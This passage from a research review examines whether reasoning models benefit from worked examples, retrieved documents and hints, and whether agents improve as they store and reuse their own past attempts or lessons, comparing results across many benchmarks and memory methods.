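R1-Distill-Llama-8B is the exception that supports this explanation. Its prompt used the more chat-like labels "User:" and "Assistant:", and its scores without examples were nearer to normal. Examples lowered its score by 13 points on AIME 2024 and nine on GSM8K, and raised it by two on MATH. So the examples probably helped the other models by making up for a bad prompt, and a better prompt might have raised their scores without examples.

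Even in this experiment, adding more than one example didn't help. The 32B model scored 56.7% on AIME 2024 with one example and between 30.0% and 43.3% with two to five.

### From 16 examples to 128

The best evidence that reasoning models gain from examples comes from much longer prompts. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* found that the reasoning models QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1 improved steadily as the researchers added examples with reasoning to maths questions. Ordinary models became erratic and often worse, and even Llama 3.3 with 70 billion parameters lost accuracy. In *Few-Shot Degradation Is Not What It Seems* (2026), that same model was the only one of 12 to lose accuracy from examples on both news and legal classification.

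On geometry, Qwen3-14B's accuracy rose seven points between 16 and 128 examples, while its thinking became 24% shorter. The researchers infer that the model had absorbed procedures from the examples and needed less deliberation. Short solutions in the prompt may also encourage shorter thinking, as they did for DeepSeek V3.2 when it read old AIME solutions, though Qwen3-14B's accuracy also rose.

The improvement is less steady in the detailed results, which also include OpenAI's GPT-5.2.

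| Questions | Solver | 16 examples (%) | 32 (%) | 64 (%) | 128 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geometry | Qwen3-14B | 66.2 | 65.8 | 65.1 | 73.1 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 76.0 | 74.7 | 75.4 | 75.8 |
| Number theory | Qwen3-14B | 86.7 | 88.0 | 86.3 | 90.9 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 89.6 | 91.1 | 88.6 | 91.5 |
| Detective novels | Qwen3-14B | 76.0 | 74.0 | 70.8 | 72.7 |
| | GPT-5.2 | 80.5 | 82.5 | 83.8 | 85.7 |

Qwen3-14B's geometry score didn't improve until the last doubling, and its score on the detective novels fell. GPT-5.2 gained five points on the novels, but its geometry score didn't change.

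A larger gap is that these comparisons start at 16 examples. If the first few examples lowered accuracy, as they did in *From Harm to Help*, the rise to 128 might only recover the lost accuracy. Testing the solver with no examples would show whether 128 are worth the space they take. The two experiments also used different examples, short finished solutions in one and R1's long working in the other.

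### Documents and short hints

Before they built Reasoning Memory, Wu and colleagues tested whether reasoning models gain from ordinary retrieved documents. They compared three instruction-tuned models with reasoning models from the same families: Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B with versions trained on R1's output, and Qwen2.5-32B with QwQ-32B. Each model answered AIME 2024, GPQA-Diamond and LiveCodeBench questions with and without three passages from a large general collection.

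The instruction-tuned models gained modestly. The reasoning models scored much higher to begin with, but they gained little from the passages and sometimes did worse with them. In the main experiment, the same collection also lowered the three solvers' average accuracy over six benchmarks from 50.0% to 43.7%.

To find out whether retrieval was at fault, Wu and colleagues replaced the passages with hints that GPT-5.2 wrote for each question. Each hint was a paragraph of 100 to 200 tokens that left out the answer and any calculation. One version gave facts, such as definitions and theorems, and the other described how to approach that type of problem. The table shows the average gain across the three benchmarks, in percentage points.

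| Model family | Instruction-tuned: facts | Instruction-tuned: procedure | Reasoning: facts | Reasoning: procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.7 | 11.4 | 8.9 | 10.6 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 7.2 | 8.3 | 6.8 | 10.1 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.1 | 12.9 | 1.9 | 2.8 |

The two smaller reasoning models gained about as much as their instruction-tuned counterparts, so they can use text that fits the question. QwQ-32B, the strongest of the six, gained very little, and on AIME both procedures and facts lowered its score slightly. All six models scored higher with procedures than with facts, but only by 0.8 to 3.3 points.

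These gains are closer to an upper limit than to what a store could provide, because GPT-5.2 read the same question the solver had to answer and may have solved it before writing the hint. A store can only supply a procedure from an older question, and Reasoning Memory's procedures added 4.7 points over the equal-budget baseline.

### The newest models

No one appears to have published a test yet that gives worked solutions to a reasoning model released in the second half of 2026 and lets it reason in full. GPT-5, which gained slightly on AIME from retrieved traces, was released in 2025.

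*Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) tested whether GPT-6.1-Terra, Gemini-3.8-Flash and Qwen3.7-Plus could work out how a set of fruit names connected and predict the one two steps away. Examples helped substantially, and GPT-6.1-Terra passed 80% with 32 of them. But the researchers turned reasoning off, or set it to low for Gemini, and limited responses to 16 tokens, so the results show that new models still learn from examples when they can't reason at length.

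Reasoning at length doesn't always help a model use examples. *The Curse of CoT* (2025) gave models input-output pairs and asked them to infer the pattern. Long-reasoning models used 40 times as many tokens as ordinary models that answered directly, but did no better.

*When 1+1 ≠ 2* (2026), a newer paper, tested GPT-5-nano on time calculations. The model scored 76.6% with two examples and 67.8% with eight, but this drop isn't good evidence that too many examples do harm, because the researchers counted missing responses as wrong. They had responses to only 412 of the 500 questions with eight examples, against 478 with two. Among the questions with a response, accuracy was about 80% with two examples and 82% with eight, though the questions without one may have been harder than average.

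Worked examples are still clearly useful for base models, which haven't yet been trained to follow instructions. The report on *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) found that longer worked examples generally raised base models' scores on MATH-500. Its developers left examples out for harder problems because examples can limit how long a model reasons.

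## Does accuracy keep rising as a model's own store grows?

Most of the stores described so far were complete before the first test question arrived. An agent can also build its store as it works, adding each finished task so that it can draw on it in later ones. If past reasoning helps, such an agent should improve with use. In most experiments, accuracy rises quickly at first and then levels off, and in some it doesn't rise at all.

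### The loop and how it goes wrong

The agent attempts a task and something checks the result. If the attempt passes, the program saves it, and the retriever can pick it when a similar task arrives. Each success makes later successes more likely, but a saved mistake can also lead to more mistakes. If GPT-3 saved its misreading of the potato question, the next question of that kind would come with a worked example of the mistake, and GPT-3 might soon repeat it and save a second copy.

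Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe a longer path by which errors spread in agents that write general rules. A faulty rule steers the agent's actions, the program saves a record of them, and the model later derives a new rule from that record. Deleting the first rule doesn't remove the error, because the record and the newer rule still contain it. The driving agent in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* performed worse with a store of its own imperfect routes than with one containing the correct routes.

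According to *Semantic Density Does Not Predict Agent-Memory Collapse* (2026), an agent that stores its own responses gets worse over a long stream of tasks, while the same agent with a frozen store stays steady. Some researchers attribute the decline to crowding, in which entries become so alike that a retriever can't separate them, but the paper's title counts against that explanation. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a similar decline when a model keeps merging and rewriting its notes. The notes help at first, but eventually the agent does worse than it would with no memory.

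A store of successes also overrepresents easy tasks. Suppose half of an agent's tasks are easy and half are hard, and it completes 90% of the easy ones and 20% of the hard ones. After 100 tasks, the store holds 45 easy successes and 10 hard ones, so only 18% of the examples come from hard tasks.

### Agents that reuse their own successes

Sarukkai, Xie and Fatahalian (2025) tested the simplest form of the loop in *Self-Generated In-Context Examples Improve LLM Agents for Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*. Their GPT-4o-mini agent worked through training tasks in three environments: ALFWorld, the text game of household tasks; InterCode-SQL, where it writes database queries to answer a user's question; and Wordcraft, where it combines elements to make new ones. Each environment reports success or failure at the end, so the program needs no vote to decide what to save.

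The store began with a few human-written examples: 18 for ALFWorld, 10 for InterCode-SQL and 4 for Wordcraft. The agent retrieves examples at every step instead of once per task. It writes down its reasoning, and the program uses that text and the goal to find similar saved attempts. The agent reads about five steps from each attempt, centred on the most similar step. Searching with the agent's reasoning resembles the trial step in BoostStep, where searching with a description of the next step worked better than searching with the question.

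The table shows success rates on separate test tasks, averaged over five runs.

| Store | ALFWorld (%) | InterCode-SQL (%) | Wordcraft (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-written examples only | 73 | 75 | 55 |
| Plus all the agent's own successes | 89 | 79 | 64 |
| Plus copying the best of five stores | 91 | 78 | 64 |
| Plus choosing the best examples | 90 | 81 | 72 |
| Plus both kinds of selection | 93 | 82 | 69 |

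Saving every success raised the success rate by 16, 4 and 9 points on three benchmarks. Most of the gains came early. On ALFWorld, the agent's success rate rose from 73% to 84% over the first 100 training tasks, and by only five more points over the other 3,400. Sarukkai and colleagues explain that gains slow because each new example appears in fewer prompts as the store grows.

Five runs of the same procedure also produced stores that differed noticeably in quality, because a lucky early success affects what the agent tries later. One selection method uses this variation by having five copies of the agent build separate stores. After 10, 20, 40 and 80 tasks, and so on, the program replaces the worst store with a copy of the best, which is the one whose agent completed the most tasks since the last comparison.

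The other method scores each saved attempt τ by what happened when the agent read it:

$$Q(\tau)=\frac{\sum_i o_i f_i(\tau)}{\sum_i f_i(\tau)}$$

Here f_i is the number of times the agent retrieved the attempt during task i, and o_i is 1 if the agent completed that task and 0 if not. An attempt retrieved six times in one successful task, twice in another and twice in a failed task scores 8/10. An attempt retrieved in fewer than three tasks gets the average success rate instead.

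On its own, this score would favour examples from easy tasks, which the agent completes anyway. The program avoids most of that bias by comparing only attempts at the same training task and keeping the highest-scoring one from the five stores. The combined store therefore has an example of every training task that any of the five agents completed, so it probably covers more hard tasks than any single store. Wider coverage can't explain the whole benefit, though. When the program kept the lowest-scoring attempt at each task instead, coverage stayed the same, but the agent did worse on ALFWorld and Wordcraft at every store size, and on InterCode-SQL only while the store was small.

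Both methods need five times as many training attempts, but they add nothing to the cost of a new task.

#### Against better models and hand-built agents

With only the hand-written examples, GPT-4o, the stronger model, completed 88% of ALFWorld tasks. GPT-4o-mini reached 89% with a store of its own successes and 93% with both kinds of selection, so the store helped about as much as switching to the stronger model. Sarukkai and colleagues didn't give GPT-4o a store of its own, so it is unclear whether the two gains add together.

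With hand-written examples and three tries at each task, GPT-4o-mini scored 92%, 80% and 64% on the three benchmarks, counting a task as solved if any try succeeded. It did nearly as well with one try and its own past successes as examples, a method that doesn't require checking whether an attempt at the test task succeeded.

AutoManual, which uses observations and commands hand-designed for ALFWorld, needed only 36 training tasks. It scored 91% with GPT-4-turbo and GPT-4o-mini together, and 72% with GPT-4o-mini alone. The self-built stores reached between 81% and 86% after 100 tasks, so the expert design greatly reduced the number of training tasks needed.

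On InterCode-SQL, an agent with a hand-written prompt scored 73%, or 84% when it was also told which parts of the database were relevant. An agent using the best self-built store scored 82% without being told this. On Wordcraft, an agent that began with an empty store improved steadily, but after 4,000 tasks it still hadn't caught up with the one that began with a few human-written examples.

### A stream of maths problems with no rise

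*GitOfThoughts* ran a similar loop on MATH-500. Qwen2.5-7B solved the 500 problems in sequence, and the program saved the verified solutions for use on later ones. Accuracy in the four successive quarters was 70.4%, 60.0%, 67.2% and 67.2%.

Each quarter has 125 problems, so these scores mean 88, 75, 84 and 84 right answers, or 331 in total. The same model solved 333 without memory. The drop in the second quarter is about 1.7 standard errors, which chance or a harder batch of problems could explain. There is no sign of a rise like the 11 points gained on ALFWorld in the first 100 tasks, even though the retriever found more solutions on the right subject as the store grew.

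Qwen2.5-7B could save only about two-thirds of the problems, probably the easier ones. But a larger store might not have helped, since the 2,000 worked solutions in the main test raised accuracy by at most 1.6 points.

### Whole attempts or short lessons?

In *ReasoningBank*, Ouyang, Yan and colleagues (2025) argue that whole attempts are too long and specific to make good examples. After each task, their system has a model judge whether the attempt succeeded and write several short lessons, which are strategies after a success and warnings after a failure. Each lesson has a title, a one-sentence description and the advice. For each new task, the agent retrieves the lessons from the most similar past tasks.

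The test was a stream of 684 tasks from WebArena, a benchmark in which agents use websites such as an online shop. The table compares the lessons with two earlier methods that save only successes, either as whole attempts or as reusable workflows.

| Solver | No memory (%) | Whole successes (%) | Workflows (%) | Lessons (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 40.5 | 42.1 | 44.1 | 48.8 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 46.7 | 47.7 | 47.6 | 53.9 |
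| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 41.7 | 42.6 | 40.8 | 46.3 |

Part of the gain came from lessons drawn from failed attempts. On the shopping tasks, Gemini-2.5-Flash scored 39.0% without memory, 46.5% with lessons from successes alone and 49.7% with lessons from both. Adding failures to the store of whole attempts raised the model's score by only about a point, and adding them to the workflows lowered it. The model correctly judged whether an attempt had succeeded only 72.7% of the time, but scores were similar with simulated judges that were 70% to 90% accurate.

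Ye, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Fragility of Self-Improving Agents*, repeated the ReasoningBank test with a stronger model, GPT-5-mini, and found much less improvement. The model completed 54.8% of WebArena tasks without memory. Stored lessons raised this to 56.3% over three runs, a gain that chance could explain, even though the researchers supplied the true result of every attempt. Stored workflows lowered it to 54.1%.

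The order of the tasks mattered more. WebArena's default order begins with easy tasks, so the store fills with sound successes before the hard tasks arrive. When Ye and colleagues shuffled the tasks, ReasoningBank scored 4.5 points below the agent without memory. Some lessons were to call a website's programming interface, which the agent couldn't do because it could only use a browser. Giving the lesson writer clearer information about the task and environment recovered 31% of the loss.

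Wang and colleagues compared whole attempts with lessons over ten rounds of practice on ALFWorld, the shopping simulation WebShop and the science game ScienceWorld. Their method saves only whole attempts. For each new task, it either shows saved attempts to the agent or has the model write advice from them, which the program then deletes. The table shows average success on separate test tasks across the three benchmarks.

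| Solver | No memory (%) | Whole attempts (%) | Saved lessons (%) | Both (%) | Whole attempts, temporary advice (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout | 24.0 | 35.6 | 33.0 | 25.3 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next | 44.5 | 59.6 | 52.3 | 55.1 | 67.5 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 53.4 | 65.2 | 61.6 | 67.6 | 68.2 |

Here whole attempts beat saved lessons for all three solvers, the reverse of Ouyang and colleagues' result. This may be because a successful search for a mug in one ALFWorld kitchen needs little change to work in another, whereas WebArena's tasks vary more and leave longer records. Temporary advice worked, which suggests that lessons are useful but become less so once saved, perhaps because the model writes them without knowing which task they will be used for. *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning* (2026) reports a related problem, in which a repair rule that helped with its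 own family of tasks caused losses when the agent retrieved it for every task.

#### A single page of notes

In *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025) had a model keep one set of notes and revise it for each question. The model gets no feedback on whether its answers are right, so it has to judge which ideas belong in the notes. In the version shown below, it first retrieves the three most similar past questions and the answers it gave, uses them to update the notes, and then answers the new question.

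| Questions | Solver | Plain prompt (%) | Detailed prompt, empty notes (%) | Three past answers pasted in (%) | Updated notes (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2020–2024 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6.7 | 30.1 | 39.1 | 40.6 |
| | GPT-4o | 9.8 | 24.1 | 24.1 | 24.8 |
| GPQA-Diamond | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 59.6 | 60.1 | 63.6 | 68.7 |
| | GPT-4o | 57.1 | 57.1 | 55.1 | 57.1 |
| Game of 24 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 12.0 | 10.0 | 11.0 | 14.0 |
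| | GPT-4o | 10.0 | 19.0 | 6.0 | 99.0 |

Claude's AIME score rose by 34 points, but 23 of those came from the detailed prompt, which includes instructions on how to work and lets the model run Python code. Memory added the other 10.5 points, nine of which came from pasting in old answers. Given Claude's accuracy, most of those answers must have been wrong, so their benefit may have come more from format and style than from method. GPT-4o gained less than a point from memory on the same questions.

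GPT-4o's result on the Game of 24 is the best case for a growing store. Early on, the model wrote a program that tries every combination of the four numbers, saved it in its notes and reused it for the rest of the 100 puzzles. Claude kept doing the arithmetic by hand and never saved a general method, and its accuracy barely rose. Reasoning models such as DeepSeek-R1 and o1 also showed little or inconsistent improvement, which Suzgun and colleagues attribute to their long solutions, which made poor notes.

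### Estimating what each lesson is worth

A saved lesson may have helped once by luck, or it may usually help but be wrong for the current task. In *Memory as Belief*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026) train a small model to estimate how likely each saved lesson is to help with a particular question. The model expresses its estimate as a beta distribution, a curve over probabilities from 0 to 1 with two parameters, α and β. With no evidence, both parameters are 1 and every probability is equally likely.

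The curve is useful because it accounts for how many times a lesson has been used. Both α and β start at 1, each success adds 1 to α, each failure adds 1 to β, and the mean is α/(α + β). A lesson with one success in one use has a mean of 2/3, or 0.67, with a wide spread. One with 97 successes in 100 uses has a mean of 98/102, or 0.96, with a narrow spread. A plain success rate would rank the first lesson higher, at 100% against 97%. The program draws a random value from each lesson's curve and combines it with similarity to choose up to three lessons, so uncertain lessons still get an occasional trial.

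To find out which lesson helped, the program runs the task again without each one in turn:

$$A_i=R-R_{-i}$$

R is 1 if the agent answered correctly with all the lessons, and R₋ᵢ is 1 if it answered correctly without lesson i. If the agent succeeds with three lessons and fails only when the second is removed, that lesson scores 1 and the others score 0. The small model learns from these scores, so the method needs the right answer to every question once the agent has attempted it, plus several extra runs.

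Xu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics, science, philosophy, programming and the mixed expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam. It raised the average score from 48.2% to 53.4% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and from 48.6% to 54.6% with Gemini-2.5-Flash. The best of five rival methods reached 49.5% and 52.1%, respectively, and two of them did slightly worse than no memory with DeepSeek. On the 60 AIME problems, the method solved five more than no memory with DeepSeek and nine more with Gemini. The method also samples three attempts per question and has a judge pick one, but three rivals given the same allowance still scored lower on the two benchmarks they checked.

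Xu and colleagues also split the stream of questions into stages and compared each stage's score with the same model's score without memory, to account for differences in difficulty between stages. The lead from using memory generally grew in later stages. They acknowledge that chance may have influenced this trend, since a GPQA-Diamond stage has only about 50 questions and one answer changes the score by about two percentage points.

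### Which kind of memory helps with questions?

*What Makes Agent Memory Useful for Reliable Unanswerable Question Handling?* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared five kinds of memory on factual questions, half of which had no answer because of a false premise or missing information. The agent could search Wikipedia. It built its store from 200 training questions, after which the store stayed fixed. The table shows results on one dataset, KUQ. The combined score gives 70% of the weight to correct answers and 30% to reasonable responses to unanswerable questions, such as declining to answer.

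| What each memory holds | DeepSeek V3.2: reasonable responses (%) | DeepSeek V3.2: correct answers (%) | DeepSeek V3.2: combined | Qwen3-235B: combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 19.5 | 51.0 | 41.6 | 42.0 |
| Condensed record of an attempt | 33.0 | 51.8 | 46.2 | 40.9 |
| One-sentence principle | 31.2 | 52.0 | 45.8 | 42.0 |
| Several specific lessons | 27.2 | 50.8 | 43.7 | 40.1 |
| Numbered steps of a success | 44.7 | 52.2 | 49.9 | 42.7 |
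| General workflow from a success | 60.8 | 50.2 | 53.4 | 44.4 |

Workflows did best for both models, but almost all of the gain came from the agent being more cautious. No kind of memory raised DeepSeek's share of correct answers by more than 1.2 points, and on a second dataset all five kinds lowered it. The agent seems to have learned from memory when to decline, which one general procedure can convey, but very little about how to find the answers.

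Condensed records worked best when they came only from successes. Qwen3-235B scored 48.4 with records from successes, 39.5 with records from failures and 40.9 with a mixture. One-sentence principles worked better when they came from failures, though even with these, Qwen scored lower than it did with no memory. This fits the shopping results in ReasoningBank, where failures were useful as lessons but not as whole attempts.

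Tan and colleagues also swapped the two models' stores, using four published memory methods. A model's own memories had an advantage of only 0.2 points, calculated with the same formula as for GPT-5-mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Memories transferred much less well between datasets than between models.

### Why do tasks that recur gain more?

ALFWorld's 3,500 training tasks fall into only six types, with nearly 600 of each on average, so a new task is usually a variation on one the agent has already done. *GitOfThoughts* found gains only from near-duplicates, and ALFWorld's tasks are closely related by design. *Speculate with Memory* (2026) measured how repetition affects a component that predicts an agent's next step. On ALFWorld, the component's accuracy rose to about 40% as experience accumulated, against 16% without memory. On PDDL, a set of planning problems, it rose from about 24% to 34%,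 while the version without memory stayed below 18%. The lead also grew on HotpotQA, where accuracy reached 27.5% against 20.5% without memory, because the component learned to recognise patterns of actions. On some other benchmarks, memory gave a lead of three to five points with no strong upward trend.

Examples from an interactive task can also contain facts that the agent has no other way to know. Sarukkai and colleagues gave their ALFWorld agent no list of valid commands, so it had to learn them from the examples. In InterCode-SQL, they split the questions randomly between training and testing, so saved queries probably revealed the structure of databases that reappeared in the test. A model solving a MATH problem already knows the notation and the rules of algebra, so an old solution adds less.

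ALFWorld also responds to every command and reports at the end whether the task succeeded, which makes the store easy to filter. Most users' questions come without an answer to check against, and Xu and colleagues' gains on one-off questions depended on having the right answer each time.

GPT-5-mini's results on the shuffled WebArena tasks show that interaction alone isn't enough. The agent also has to succeed often enough to fill the store. On ScienceWorld, *GitOfThoughts* found no learning over 66 tasks with an agent that averaged a score of about 12%, which the researchers consider too weak for a fair test. But a weak agent can still learn. In Wang and colleagues' ScienceWorld test, Llama-4-Scout completed 9.4% of tasks without memory and 20.0% with whole attempts saved over ten rounds of practice.
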